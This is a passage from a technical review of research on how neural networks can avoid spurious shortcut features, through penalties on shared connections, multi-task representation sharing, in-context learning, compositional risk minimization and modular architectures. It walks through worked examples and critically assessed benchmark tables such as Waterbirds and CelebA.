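| 1 feature feeding all 16 | 256 | 4 |

The two penalties in effect set a preferred fan-out, the number of later features that each feature feeds. If α and β are the strengths of the penalties and k is the fan-out, the combined penalty per connection is αk + β/√k, which is lowest at k = (β/2α)^(2/3). When β is 16α, for example, the preferred fan-out is four.

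Neither formula refers to environments, so dividing the same images among them differently would leave both penalties unchanged for a given mask. The penalties therefore measure fan-out within the network, not reuse across environments. Ashok and colleagues argue that training on several environments activates only the weights those environments share, but they don't test this. A colour detector in an early layer could feed many later features and so easily avoid being penalised. Zhang and colleagues found that colour was the more widespread feature in their network, which suggests that selecting for high fan-out might even favour the colour shortcut.

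The table gives test accuracy for a convolutional network (CNN) and a fully connected one. In Rotated MNIST, the environments differ in the angle of the digits.

| Network | Objective | Colored MNIST | With penalties | Rotated MNIST | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | ERM | 35.2% | 38.2% | 96.5% | 96.7% |
| CNN | IRM | 67.7% | 71.9% | 97.3% | 98.1% |
| Fully connected | ERM | 34.3% | 36.9% | 94.5% | 95.4% |
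| Fully connected | IRM | 72.6% | 75.6% | 97.4% | 97.9% |

Every figure improves, by 3 to 4 points on Colored MNIST and by at most 1 point on Rotated MNIST. If Colored MNIST has its usual two labels, random guessing would score 50%, and the ERM networks score below that with or without the penalties. They still rely on colour, which points to the wrong label in most test images. The substantial improvement comes from IRM, which does compare environments.

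The highest score, 75.6%, is slightly above what a model that read every digit correctly would get on the original Colored MNIST, so the data or the tuning may have differed from the original.

The paper is a two-page student abstract that describes its results as preliminary. It reports no variation between runs, doesn't test the two penalties separately and doesn't compare them with a plain sparsity penalty, so the gains could come from having fewer connections of any kind. A more direct test of the hypothesis would be to learn a separate mask for each environment and keep only the weights that all the masks share. Even that might not remove colour on Colored MNIST, because colour predicts the label in both training environments and both masks could keep the weights that use it.

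## Representations shared across many tasks

Ashok and colleagues measured reuse by counting connections inside one network. A representation can also be reused across many tasks, each with its own labels. For example, a network might use the same features to tell waterbirds from landbirds and to tell sparrows from finches. Water in the background helps with the first task but probably not the second, while beak shape helps with both. If the network can represent only a few features, training on both tasks should favor beak shape.

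### How sharing narrows the hypothesis space

Suppose a predictor consists of a representation, which computes k features using W adjustable weights, and a head, which combines those features into an answer. A learner with only one task has to search over every combination of representation and head. If earlier tasks have already fixed the representation, the learner only has to search over heads for a new task, and each head has about k weights.

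Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, a paper first published in 2000, analyses how a learner can find such a representation. The learner draws n tasks at random from a distribution over tasks, and m labelled examples for each. It then picks the representation on which the best heads have the lowest average training error. For neural networks with bounded weights, and for a fixed accuracy and confidence, a sufficient number of examples per task is of order

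m = k + W/n

The first term is the number of examples needed to learn the task's own head, and the second is the task's share of the examples needed to learn the features. With 50 features and 100,000 weights, and ignoring constant factors, a single task needs 100,050 examples. With 100 tasks, each needs 1,050, and with 10,000 tasks, each needs 60. The total over all tasks, nk + W, still grows as tasks are added.

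Baxter also proves a lower bound of the same form for binary features, so no algorithm can do better on every set of tasks, up to a logarithmic factor. Features that work well on on the order of W tasks will probably also work on new tasks from the same distribution, and each new task then needs only about k examples. Far fewer tasks may be enough. In an earlier experiment that Baxter describes, features with several hundred thousand parameters were learned from 400 Japanese characters and were good enough to classify about 2,600 others.

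The guarantee is an average over tasks, so it can hide failures just as average accuracy can. If the average error is 2%, as many as a tenth of the tasks could have 20% error. The guarantee also assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and that each task's test data resembles its training data. A background that predicts the label in all of these tasks counts as a good feature, and sharing the representation makes it easier to learn.

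### How many tasks it takes to drop a spurious feature

Reusing features across tasks can remove spurious ones if they predict the label in only some tasks. Suppose there are 1,000 spurious features, and each predicts the label in any one task with probability 0.3, independently of the other features and tasks. If the learner keeps only features that have worked in every task so far, the expected number of spurious features left after n tasks is 1,000 × 0.3ⁿ.

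| Tasks | Spurious features expected to remain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 300 |
| 3 | 27 |
| 6 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.006 |

After six tasks there is about an even chance that at least one spurious feature remains, but after ten the chance is 0.6%. The number of tasks required grows slowly with the number of spurious features. With a million spurious features instead of a thousand, twelve tasks would leave about 0.5 of them on average.

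This is much more encouraging than the result of Rosenfeld and colleagues, who found that invariant risk minimization can need more environments than there are spurious features. The results differ because the calculation here tests each feature separately. The table is therefore optimistic for real networks, which can also mix features. A mixture may work in all ten tasks even if none of the features in it does, like the earlier combination of background and lighting.

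The assumption of independence matters even more. If the photographs in every task show each animal in its usual habitat, the background predicts the label with probability 1 and survives any number of tasks. Partial dependence also weakens the filter. If 60 tasks use photographs from only three collections, and each spurious feature either works throughout a collection or fails throughout it, then 27 features are expected to remain, the same as after three independent tasks. Ten tasks from ten unrelated collections would leave an expected 0.006. Variety of contexts removes spurious features, so adding tasks helps only if it adds variety.

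Keeping only the features that work in every task can also remove core features. Beak shape doesn't help tell cars from trucks, so a learner following this rule would drop it once that task was included. The rule suits tasks where the question is the same and only the context changes. When the questions differ, it is more suitable to require that each task use few features and share them with other tasks where possible.

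### Few features per task

In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) study what happens when each task can use only a few features. They focus on disentangled representations, in which each feature matches one underlying property of the input, such as colour or position, except possibly in scale.

Suppose one representation outputs shape and background as separate numbers, and another outputs their sum and difference. The second is entangled but loses no information, since half the sum of its two outputs gives the shape. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that a linear classifier fitted without a penalty makes the same predictions from either representation. A classifier limited to one feature, however, can use shape alone only if the representation is disentangled. In their simulations, disentangled features with an L1 penalty gave the most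 accurate predictions when only 5% of the features mattered and examples were scarce. With many examples, all the methods they compared did about equally well.

Conversely, their main theorem shows that, under its assumptions, a representation must be disentangled if it allows a perfect fit to every task and each task's head uses no more features than the true rule for that task. Such a representation would provide the meaningful features that the theory of Aaronson and colleagues assumes. Unlike many results of this type, the theorem allows the underlying properties to be correlated.

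The theorem assumes that there are infinitely many tasks and that they vary enough. Here too, a large number of tasks doesn't make up for a lack of variety. If every task that used shape also used background, always in the ratio 2 to 1, a single feature equal to 2 × shape + background would serve all of them, and nothing in the tasks would force the network to separate shape from background.

Even a perfectly disentangled representation would include the background as a feature, and, as before, limiting the number of features can't make a new head rely on shape instead.

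### Adding a penalty for unshared features

Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning*, turn the two requirements into penalties. Their network has one shared representation and a separate linear head for each task. Training repeats these steps:

1. Make a batch of tasks, each by choosing some classes at random and drawing two separate sets of images from them.
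2. Fit each task's head on its first set of images, using both penalties.
3. Adjust the representation to reduce the heads' errors on the second set.

The penalties on the heads are

α · (average absolute weight) − β · (sum over features m of p_m log p_m)

where p_m is feature m's share of the total absolute weight in all the heads, and α and β set the strengths. The first part is an L1 penalty, and the second is the entropy of the shares, which is low when the tasks concentrate their weight on the same features. If two tasks each put equal weight on two features, the entropy is 0.69 when they use the same two and 1.39 when they use four different ones. The L1 penalty is the same in both cases.

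Fumero and colleagues tested the penalties on simple drawings of shapes with known properties. Each of the 18 tasks depended on two properties, and other properties could be spuriously correlated with the labels. The network had six features to represent three properties. On a scale where 100 means that features and properties match perfectly, it scored 27.8 without penalties, 71.9 with the L1 penalty alone and 98.8 with both. With only the L1 penalty, it tended to split a property across several features or duplicate it. When β was too high, different properties collapsed into the same few features.

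Fumero and colleagues also prove that, under idealized conditions, sufficiently varied tasks make it possible to recover the underlying properties. The proof assumes that these properties are independent of each other, which rules out a correlation between bird and background. They acknowledge that real data probably violates their assumptions.

Their experiments on real data compare the method with ERM. For both, they fitted a new head on an equal number of training images from each class. The table gives test accuracy. PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome are collections from DomainBed in which one environment at a time serves as the test set.

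| Test data | ERM | With both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, landbirds on water | 52.1% | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 68.5% | 85.0% |
| Camelyon17, images from a new hospital | 70.3% | 74.1% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 78.4% |
| OfficeHome | 67.5% | 70.9% |

The gain on Waterbirds is large, but the worst-group accuracy of 73.0% is well below the 86.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with group DRO, which uses group labels. Fumero and colleagues' method doesn't use group labels in training, although the balanced Waterbirds validation set helps in choosing α and β.

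The variety of tasks probably doesn't explain this gain. Waterbirds has only two classes, so choosing classes at random produces the same classification problem every time, with different images. The background also matches the bird about equally often in each task. The gain may instead come from the sparse heads or from testing each head on images it wasn't fitted to.

Camelyon17 also has a single task, detecting cancer in tissue, but its training images come from three hospitals. Fumero and colleagues suggest that the sharing penalty favours features that are useful in all three over features tied to one hospital. As support, they report that stronger sharing in the final head further improved accuracy on new hospitals but somewhat reduced it on the training hospitals.

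### When another task supplies the shortcut

Sharing can also make shortcuts more likely. If a model learns to recognize both cows and scenes, its shared representation has to include the background, because the scene task needs it. The cow classifier can then use the background too. In *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prove that for two binary classification tasks with correlated labels, the most accurate classifier for either task gives some weight to the other task's features.

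Suppose the labels "cow" and "pasture" agree in 80% of the training images, and the features for each task indicate their own label correctly 90% of the time. The pasture features then agree with the cow label in 74% of images (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). The right weight for each set of features is the logarithm of the odds that it agrees with the cow label, which is 2.20 for the cow features and 1.05 for the pasture features. The best cow classifier therefore gives the pasture features almost half as much weight as the cow features. If the two labels are unrelated, the right weight for the pasture features is zero, but a classifier trained on limited data will still give them a small weight by chance.

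The proof doesn't depend on training the two tasks together. Using the pasture would help a network trained only on cows for the same reason, if it had learned to detect it. The second task requires the representation to contain good pasture features, so the cow head can use them with almost no further learning.

Hu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on artificial data with known causes and on Multi-MNIST, where each image contains two digits and each task is to read one of them. The correlation between the tasks' labels changed after training. To measure reliance on irrelevant features, they divided the strength of the output's response to small changes in those features by the strength of its response to small changes in all features.

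| Data | Training | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Reliance on irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | one task | 93.1% | 90.6% | 12.8% |
| Artificial | both tasks | 93.6% | 88.2% | 24.6% |
| Multi-MNIST | one task | 98.1% | 87.4% | 26.1% |
| Multi-MNIST | both tasks | 98.7% | 84.6% | 32.8% |

Training on both tasks slightly raised training accuracy but lowered validation accuracy by 2 to 3 points, so the drop doesn't come from a failure to fit the training data. The networks trained on one task also relied on irrelevant features, but less heavily.

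The proposed remedy, MT-CRL, replaces the single representation with several modules and learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each connection from a module to a task. One penalty discourages correlations between the outputs of different modules, so that cow features and pasture features end up in different modules. A second keeps the number of connections small. A third penalizes connections whose gradients differ between parts of the data with different distributions, so a task should drop a module that helps it in only some of those parts.

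MT-CRL also has an entropy term, but with the opposite sign to that of Fumero and colleagues. It rewards spreading the connections evenly over the modules, whereas their penalty rewards concentrating weight on a few features. The two methods therefore encourage different amounts of sharing, though both push each task to use few modules or features.

Hu and colleagues report that MT-CRL improves performance by an average of 5.5% over five datasets, including film ratings and street scenes. They created distribution shifts by splitting the data by attributes such as a film's release date. MT-CRL's penalty on differing gradients requires training data from several distributions, which is also what the invariance methods use as evidence of what is spurious.

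### Learning from examples in the input

The methods described so far learn a new task by fitting a new head. A transformer can also learn a task from labelled examples in its input, without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) asked whether a transformer could be trained to learn this way while ignoring spurious features. Each input contained up to 512 labelled images followed by a query image to classify. The transformer received the images as features from DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder.

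The researchers first trained the transformer on sequences made only from Waterbirds, and it memorized the task and ignored the examples. Its worst-group accuracy was 87.0% with four examples and no better with 512, at 84.8%. To prevent this, they shuffled the order of the image features differently for each sequence, so that the transformer had to work out from the examples what each position meant. They also chose the queries so that every group was equally common among them, while the background still matched the bird in 90% of the examples. The transformer could then lower its training loss only by ignoring the background.

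DINOv2's features contain more information about the bird than about the background, which makes Waterbirds easier than usual. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore made a harder version, Waterbirds-severe, by adding a fixed pattern to the features that reveals the background perfectly. A transformer trained on this version with both changes reached 90.2% accuracy on the worst group with 512 examples, compared with 86.9% for group DRO and 75.7% for ERM.

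But the transformer had learned to ignore one background signal. After training on ordinary Waterbirds, it got every majority image right on Waterbirds-severe and every minority image wrong. When the task was to identify the background, so that the bird became the spurious feature, its worst-group accuracy was 9.3%. It could still learn new tasks that had no spurious features, and distinguished pairs of bird species with 99.7% accuracy after 100 examples.

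Harutyunyan and colleagues then trained on many tasks made from photographs of 191 categories of living things. For each sequence, they picked two categories and a random set of up to 199 image features. In 10% of the images in each category, they replaced these features with those of an image from the other category. The features then acted as a shortcut that failed on the altered images and changed from one sequence to the next.

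On categories it had never seen, the transformer classified 99.1% of minority images correctly after 400 examples. Group DRO reached 99.0% and ERM 98.4% on the same data, so this test barely separates the methods. The test on the two bird datasets is more informative. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 256 examples, using the version of the transformer that also receives the examples' group labels.

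| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-severe |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.1% | 65.4% |
| Group DRO | 89.8% | 78.6% |
| Transformer trained on the same dataset | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Transformer trained on many other tasks | 92.2% | 2.3% |

On Waterbirds, training on other tasks worked almost as well as training on Waterbirds itself, but on Waterbirds-severe it failed almost completely. When Harutyunyan and colleagues varied the strength of the added pattern, the transformer kept working until the pattern was about 40% as large as the average set of image features.

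The condition on reuse may explain this. The training tasks varied in their categories and in which features were spurious, but every shortcut was created by copying a limited set of features. A transformer could therefore do well on all of the tasks with a method that works only for shortcuts of that kind. Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest a similar explanation and recommend training on more types of spurious features.

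All these results depend on group labels, at least for choosing the training queries. Making artificial tasks avoids having to collect these labels, because whoever adds a shortcut to a task knows which images the shortcut fails on.

### Learning which features to ignore

If the designer knows what the spurious feature is, training can use that knowledge directly. McConnell (2025), in *Meta Learning Not to Learn*, considers a learner that has many tasks but data from only one environment, such as a hospital training models for several diseases on its own scans. The learner is given the value of the spurious feature, or nuisance, for every training example but not at test time. It may also receive a description of each task.

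McConnell's experiments use artificial data with a label y, equal to 0 or 1, a nuisance z, and two inputs:

x1 = b + 3y − z + strong noise

x2 = b + 3y + z + weak noise

Here b differs between tasks, and the link between z and y differs between environments. Adding x1 and x2 cancels the nuisance, but x1 is so noisy that an ordinary learner relies mostly on x2. Suppose b is 0 and z averages 2 when y is 1 and −2 when y is 0. Then x2 averages 5 when y is 1 and −2 when y is 0, and a threshold of 1.5 separates the labels well. If the link between z and y reverses at test time, x2 averages 1 when y is 1 and 2 when y is 0, and the same threshold gets most examples wrong.

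Telling the learner the value of b improved its predictions in the training environment but made them much worse when the link changed and examples were few. Without b, the learner can't tell whether a high x2 comes from the task or from the label and nuisance. Knowing b makes x2 a clearer signal in training, which gives the learner more reason to rely on x2, so correct information about a task can strengthen a shortcut.

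McConnell's method, RIME, first weights each training example by P(y)/P(y | z). In the bird example, images with matching backgrounds get a weight of about 0.53 and the others get 10, so the background no longer predicts the label. RIME then trains a representation with a penalty on any remaining information about the nuisance. A second network, the critic, estimates how much remains. Knowing b then helped in both the old and the new environments, but only if the critic also took the task into account. Otherwise the representation kept a trace of the nuisance, and knowing b again made predictions worse in new environments.

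RIME assumes that the nuisance relates to the label in the same way in every training task, so that one set of weights can serve them all. McConnell tested it only on artificial data, where a simple sum removes the nuisance but keeps a signal about the label. A representation that does both may not exist for photographs or medical scans.

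## Modules recombined in new combinations

A shortcut often fails on images that combine familiar parts in a new way. A learner trained on waterbirds on water, landbirds on land and landbirds on water has seen both kinds of bird and both backgrounds, but never a waterbird on land. If it represents the bird and the background separately and has a fixed rule for combining them, it may classify such a picture correctly without having seen one. Most of the methods described so far need at least a few minority images, or several environments or tasks, but recombination could in principle work when a whole group is missing.

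### When scores add up

Suppose a model gives an image a score for each combination of bird and background, and the score is high if the image fits that combination. Suppose also that each score is the sum of a part for the bird and a part for the background. If the first number is 0 for landbird and 1 for waterbird, and the second is 0 for water and 1 for land, then

s(1,1) = s(1,0) + s(0,1) − s(0,0)

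This holds because replacing "landbird" with "waterbird" changes the score by the same amount on either background. Three combinations therefore determine the fourth.

In a picture of a waterbird on land, the bird might add 3 to every "waterbird" score and the background 4 to every "land" score.

| Combination | Present in training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| landbird on water | yes | 0 |
| waterbird on water | yes | 3 |
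| landbird on land | yes | 4 |
| waterbird on land | no | 3 + 4 − 0 = 7 |

Suppose a classifier is given an image of a waterbird on land, the one combination of bird and background missing from its training data. If it can choose only among the three combinations from training, it picks "landbird on land", because the background is clearer than the bird. It gets the right answer from the same evidence if it can also choose "waterbird on land".

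The formula fails when the parts interact. Water hides a swimming bird's legs, so a model that has seen waterbirds only on water may treat visible legs as evidence against a waterbird. Suppose the legs lower the "waterbird" scores by 4. The score for "waterbird on water" is then −1, and the formula gives −1 + 4 − 0 = 3 for "waterbird on land", which is less than the 4 for "landbird on land". The correct score needs an extra term of +4, because legs are no evidence against a waterbird standing on land. That term occurs only in the missing combination, so the other three combinations can't determine its value.

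### Compositional risk minimization

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, turn the additive rule into a training method, CRM. They assume that the images in each group follow an additive energy distribution:

P(image | bird, background) = exp(−E₁(image, bird) − E₂(image, background)) / Z(bird, background)

An energy is a number that is low when the image fits the description, so −E₁ − E₂ serves as the score above. For each group, Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The energies can be almost any functions of the image, including neural networks, but no single energy may depend on both the bird and the background. The images within each group must also look the same at test time as in training.

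The method has four steps:

1. Train a network to predict both the bird and the background. It outputs one energy for each bird and one for each background. The score of a group is minus the sum of its two energies, plus the logarithm of its share of the training data, minus a learned bias that stands in for log Z.
2. Compute a new bias for every group, including the missing one.
3. For a test image, score all four groups with the new biases, treat the groups as equally common, and convert the scores to probabilities.
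4. Add up the probabilities of the groups that share a bird, which gives the probability of each label.

The second step is needed because the training set has no examples from which to fit the missing group's bias. Z is a sum over all possible images, which nobody can compute directly. But the training images are a sample of possible images, so averaging their contributions, each divided by how common such images are in training, gives an estimate of the sum. This estimate is probably unreliable if the missing group looks very different from everything in the training set.

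Mahajan and colleagues illustrate the method with points in a plane. Four groups form round clouds with variance 1, centred on (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the last cloud is missing from training. The classifier must tell whether a point's group is positive or negative in each direction. At the centre of the missing cloud, the best possible classifier for the other three groups gives the correct sign in each direction a probability of 47%, however many examples it is trained on. Including the fourth group in the calculation raises this to 88%.

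### Which missing groups can be reached

Two attributes, such as bird and background, form a table with a row for each bird and a column for each background. Two cells that occur in training are linked if they share a row or a column. Mahajan and colleagues prove that a missing cell is recoverable if a chain of linked cells connects its row to its column. Otherwise, some model matches every training group perfectly but is wrong about the missing group.

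In Waterbirds, three of the four cells form such a chain, so CRM can recover the fourth. If both minority groups are missing, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, so the bird and background labels carry the same information. The two remaining cells share neither a row nor a column, and CRM has no guarantee for either missing group. CRM also can't help with a part that never occurs in training, such as the yellow top-left pixel.

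The pooled robot data that Xing and colleagues analysed has a similar gap. Two collections that share no camera positions or tasks form separate blocks in the table. Under the additive assumption, adding one combination, such as one laboratory's task filmed from the other's camera position, would connect the blocks and make every other combination recoverable.

A few well-chosen cells can be enough. For 10 birds and 10 backgrounds, 19 of the 100 cells can link all the rows and columns. If the combinations are chosen at random, with m attributes of d values each, then

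2c(md + d log d)

draws are enough with a probability above 1 − 1/c, provided d is large enough. Taken at face value, this means that about 3,300 random combinations suffice for six attributes of ten values each, out of a million possible ones, with 95% probability. For two attributes, the formula requires about 1,700 draws from a table with only 100 cells, so it is informative only when there are many attributes. All these results assume that the model has learned each training group perfectly, which takes far more than one image per cell.

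### Results with a whole group removed

To test CRM, Mahajan and colleagues removed one group at a time from the training and validation data of standard benchmarks and left the test data unchanged. The table gives worst-group accuracy across all four test groups, averaged over three runs. Supervised logit adjustment (sLA) is an earlier method that uses group labels to correct a classifier's scores for imbalances in the training data.

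| Dataset | Missing group | ERM | Group DRO | sLA | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | none | 62.3% | 87.3% | 89.7% | 86.0% |
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 67.0% | 59.7% | 82.3% | 83.0% |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 28.0% | 11.7% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 38.3% | 67.0% | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 38.7% | 31.0% | 69.0% | 75.0% |
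| CelebA | none | 52.0% | 91.0% | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | woman, not blond | 37.7% | 75.0% | 82.3% | 81.0% |
| CelebA | man, not blond | 86.7% | 72.7% | 71.3% | 85.0% |
| CelebA | woman, blond | 4.0% | 71.7% | 21.3% | 73.3% |
| CelebA | man, blond | 27.7% | 51.7% | 54.7% | 88.0% |

The most relevant results are those where the rarest group is missing. Group DRO can't give more weight to a group that has no images. Removing the 56 waterbirds on land from Waterbirds lowered group DRO's accuracy by 20 points and CRM's by 2. Removing the blond men from CelebA lowered group DRO's accuracy by 39 points and CRM's by 1.

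On Waterbirds, CRM's advantage over sLA is small and uncertain. Averaged over the four choices of missing group, CRM scores 78.7% and sLA 77.3%, with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.4 points. Mahajan and colleagues emphasize that CRM does better in the worst case, but the two methods' worst cases involve different missing groups. When landbirds on water were missing, sLA scored higher. On CelebA, CRM has a clear advantage, averaging 81.8%, compared with 67.8% for the next best method, group DRO.

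These averages need care because removing a group can also remove the shortcut. In one row, ERM did much better when men who are not blond were missing from CelebA than it did on the full dataset. Those 66,874 images make "men are not blond" a useful rule. Without them, every man in the training set is blond, but men make up only 1.4% of the images, so a classifier gains little from using gender.

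Waterbirds suits the additive assumption, because a pasted bird looks the same on either background. CelebA consists of real photographs, so the good result there is better evidence that the assumption is flexible enough to be useful. CRM's worst result was on MultiNLI, where it reached 31.0% with one of the six groups missing, though no other method exceeded 20%.

Two further experiments show that CRM's gains depend on computing a new bias and on assuming that all groups are equally common. When CRM kept the biases it had learned in training, its average worst-group accuracy fell by 23 points on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Replacing the equal-frequency assumption with the true test frequencies raised average accuracy on CelebA from 91.1% to 94.3% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 81.8% to 34.1%. If blond men are rare, guessing that a man is not blond is usually right, and CRM avoids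 this guess only because its users specify equal group frequencies.

CRM's advantage grew when CelebA had four spurious attributes (gender, glasses, hat and earrings), which combine with hair colour to make 32 groups. With one group missing, CRM averaged 63.2% on the worst group, while the next best method averaged 34.3%. CRM uses a separate energy for each attribute, and the other methods treat the 16 combinations of spurious attributes as unrelated values. But CRM needs a label for every attribute of every training image, so it can't protect against a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

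### Recombination and shortcut reliance

A model can fail on a new combination because it can't put the parts together, or because it learned to use one part to predict the other. When one group in a two-by-two table is missing from the training data, testing on that group tests for both problems at once. If no waterbird appears on land in training, land perfectly predicts "landbird", so relying on land helps a classifier fit the training data.

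In a larger table, failure to recombine can be tested separately from reliance on a shortcut. Suppose 10 birds appear equally often on 10 backgrounds, except that one combination is missing. On the affected background, each of the other nine birds has a probability of 11% instead of 10%, so the background is almost useless as a shortcut. A model that fails on the missing combination has a problem with recombination, but one that passes might still rely on a strong shortcut if the data contained one.

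NICO++, a photographic benchmark with 60 classes and 6 contexts, is closer to this second case, since 23 of its 360 groups are missing from training. Mahajan and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy on NICO++ of 40.3% for CRM and 35.3% for ERM, with standard errors of 4.3 and 2.3 points, so the difference may be noise. CRM's large gains came from the small tables, where removing a group also changes how well the spurious attribute predicts the label.

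Most research on modular networks tests only recombination, so it is weaker evidence about shortcuts than it may appear.

### Modules that compete for the input

CRM has separate energies, but a single network usually computes them. One can also divide the network itself. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, do this for sequences such as video. Their network consists of several small recurrent modules, each with its own weights and its own state, which it carries from one time step to the next. Each step works as follows:

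1. Every module compares its state with the parts of the current input, and with an empty input made of zeros, and divides its attention among them.
2. A fixed number of modules become active, namely those that pay the least attention to the empty input.
3. The active modules read the input and update their states, while the others keep theirs unchanged.
4. The active modules read information from the other modules through a second attention step.

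The design suits scenes whose parts mostly change independently, such as two balls that affect each other only when they collide. To model k fully independent processes, an ordinary recurrent network must learn to set a fraction (k − 1)/k of its connections to exactly zero, which is 83% for six processes. Dividing the network into separate modules sets most of these connections to zero from the start.

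Goyal and colleagues trained the network on sequences with distinct temporal patterns. Different modules became active for different patterns, and the network generalized well when some of the patterns changed.

The same design should help with distractors, which are added objects irrelevant to the task, because a module that doesn't read a distractor keeps its state. But a spurious feature, unlike a new distractor, predicts the label in training. The network learns what to attend to by lowering its training loss, and if water is such a feature, a module that reads the water lowers that loss. The competition doesn't penalize this, so the background could get a module of its own.

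Sparse mixture-of-experts models raise the same problem. In these models, a small network called a router sends each input, or each part of it, to a few of many "expert" subnetworks. For domain generalization, researchers hope that experts will specialize in visual properties that recur in every environment, so that the model can handle a new environment just by selecting a new combination of experts.

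Whether this happens depends on what the router responds to. If a router sends Waterbirds images that show land to one expert and those that show water to another, the land expert receives 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds. It can't use the background to tell them apart, because all its images show land, but it can answer "landbird" every time and be right for 98.4% of them. The system still relies on the background, because the router uses it to choose the expert. The land expert also can't reuse what the water expert learns from its 1,057 waterbirds, so it must learn what a waterbird looks like from 56 images.

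Routers are also hard to train. Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, review studies of routing networks that found unstable training and collapse, in which the network ends up using only some of its modules. Other studies they review found that networks with a suitable modular design often failed to use it well.

### How many examples a modular network needs

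The main theoretical argument for modules is that they can reduce the amount of training data needed. Boopathy and colleagues study tasks whose input varies in m independent directions. A general-purpose learner needs examples from throughout this space, which grows exponentially with m. If the answer is a sum of functions that each depend on only b directions, a network with the same structure can learn each function in a much smaller space.

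To calculate the effect, they treat a network's output as a linear function of its weights. In their model, the share of the target that a network with p weights can't represent is

(p + 1)^(−Ω^(−m))

where Ω is a constant greater than 1. For a modular network on a modular task, b replaces m. If Ω is 1.5 and the network has 1,000 weights, this share is 76% when m is 8 and 5% when b is 2. To bring the first figure down to 5%, an ordinary network would need about 10³⁴ weights and almost as many examples.

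The modular network must also learn which directions each module should read, which adds a term proportional to m to the formula for its error. For a task with a single output, this term disappears once there are at least as many examples as weights, so Boopathy and colleagues describe the number of examples needed as independent of m.

The theory requires the task to have the same additive structure as the network. It also assumes that the test data comes from the training distribution, so it doesn't cover shortcuts. In experiments with ordinary networks on sums of sine waves, the errors followed the predicted trends but were higher than predicted when data was scarce.

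Because a modular design alone often isn't enough, Boopathy and colleagues add a learning rule that aligns the network's modules with those of the task. They report that the rule improves generalization inside and outside the training distribution, on sine waves and on Compositional CIFAR-10, an image task. These results support the claim about learning modular tasks in high dimensions. They would be relevant to shortcuts only if one part of the input predicted another part's label in training but not at test time.

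### Whether modularity has to be built in

Modules sometimes have to be designed because ordinary training does not always produce them, even when a task has separate parts. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained a network with three hidden layers to compute a different function of each of four input numbers. The network mixed the inputs in its early layers and separated them again later, although the obvious solution is to keep each input in its own channel. Far more settings of the weights solve the task by mixing the inputs than by keeping them separate.

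Adding random noise to the neurons changed the result, but only if the noise was larger for more active neurons. The network then formed four separate channels. Noise of constant size did not have this effect. Qian and colleagues show for a network with one hidden layer that constant noise is equivalent to weight decay, which suggests that weight decay won't produce modules either. The noise that works is equivalent to a penalty on

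the sum over connections of (weight)² × |activity of the sending neuron|^α

where α is 1 or 2. With α = 0, this is ordinary weight decay. Too much noise made the network's answers less accurate, so its strength needs tuning.

However, modules emerged only with enough training examples, and the number required grows exponentially with the number of separate parts in the task, which is the growth modules are supposed to avoid. Qian and colleagues also report that networks built with modules from the start generalized and extrapolated far better than networks without them. Together, these results favour building modules in when the designer knows what the parts are. The experiment was also easier than a problem with shortcuts, because the four inputs were independent. If two inputs nearly always agreed, as bird and background do, a network would benefit less from processing them separately.

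Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different method in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They trained small networks to draw a single picture, such as a skull or a butterfly, by computing the colour at each position. They changed one weight at a time and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. The compositional score is the fraction of weights that pass this test.

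For each picture, the score peaked at a particular depth and dropped quickly with more or fewer layers. The score also depended more on which connections remained than on how many. Three standard pruning methods scored zero on all three test pictures, while a method that removes neurons similar to others in the same layer scored above zero with the same number of weights.

Their theory explains the narrow peak less well. According to the theory, nearly every network that fits the picture at the best width and depth is compositional. But for a picture made of four parts with two inputs each, the paper's own upper bound on the share of compositional networks at that width and depth is 0.01%.

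The experiments measure whether a picture survives small changes to the network that draws it. They don't test recombination or shortcuts, since each network draws one picture and never receives a new combination. A network that passes may well have reusable parts, but it could still rely on a spurious feature in a classification task.

### Which combinations training must contain

Even a model with suitable parts needs training that uses them in enough different contexts. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of simple functions, such as sorting a string and then shifting each letter by one. They then tested the models on other sequences that used the same functions. "Direct" models learned only from the final output, while "step-by-step" models also learned from the result after each function.

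When the functions were random one-to-one substitutions of letters, step-by-step models got nearly all the new sequences right, while direct models got none. The intermediate results show where one function ends and the next begins, much as background labels do for CRM.

When direct models appeared to generalize, it was mainly because different sequences can amount to the same function. For example, sorting a string doesn't change its most frequent letter, so a model that has learned to find that letter also gets the answer right when sorting comes first. Pruthi and colleagues controlled for this using six string functions. Direct models scored 4% when no test sequence was equivalent to a training sequence, and 70% when all of them were.

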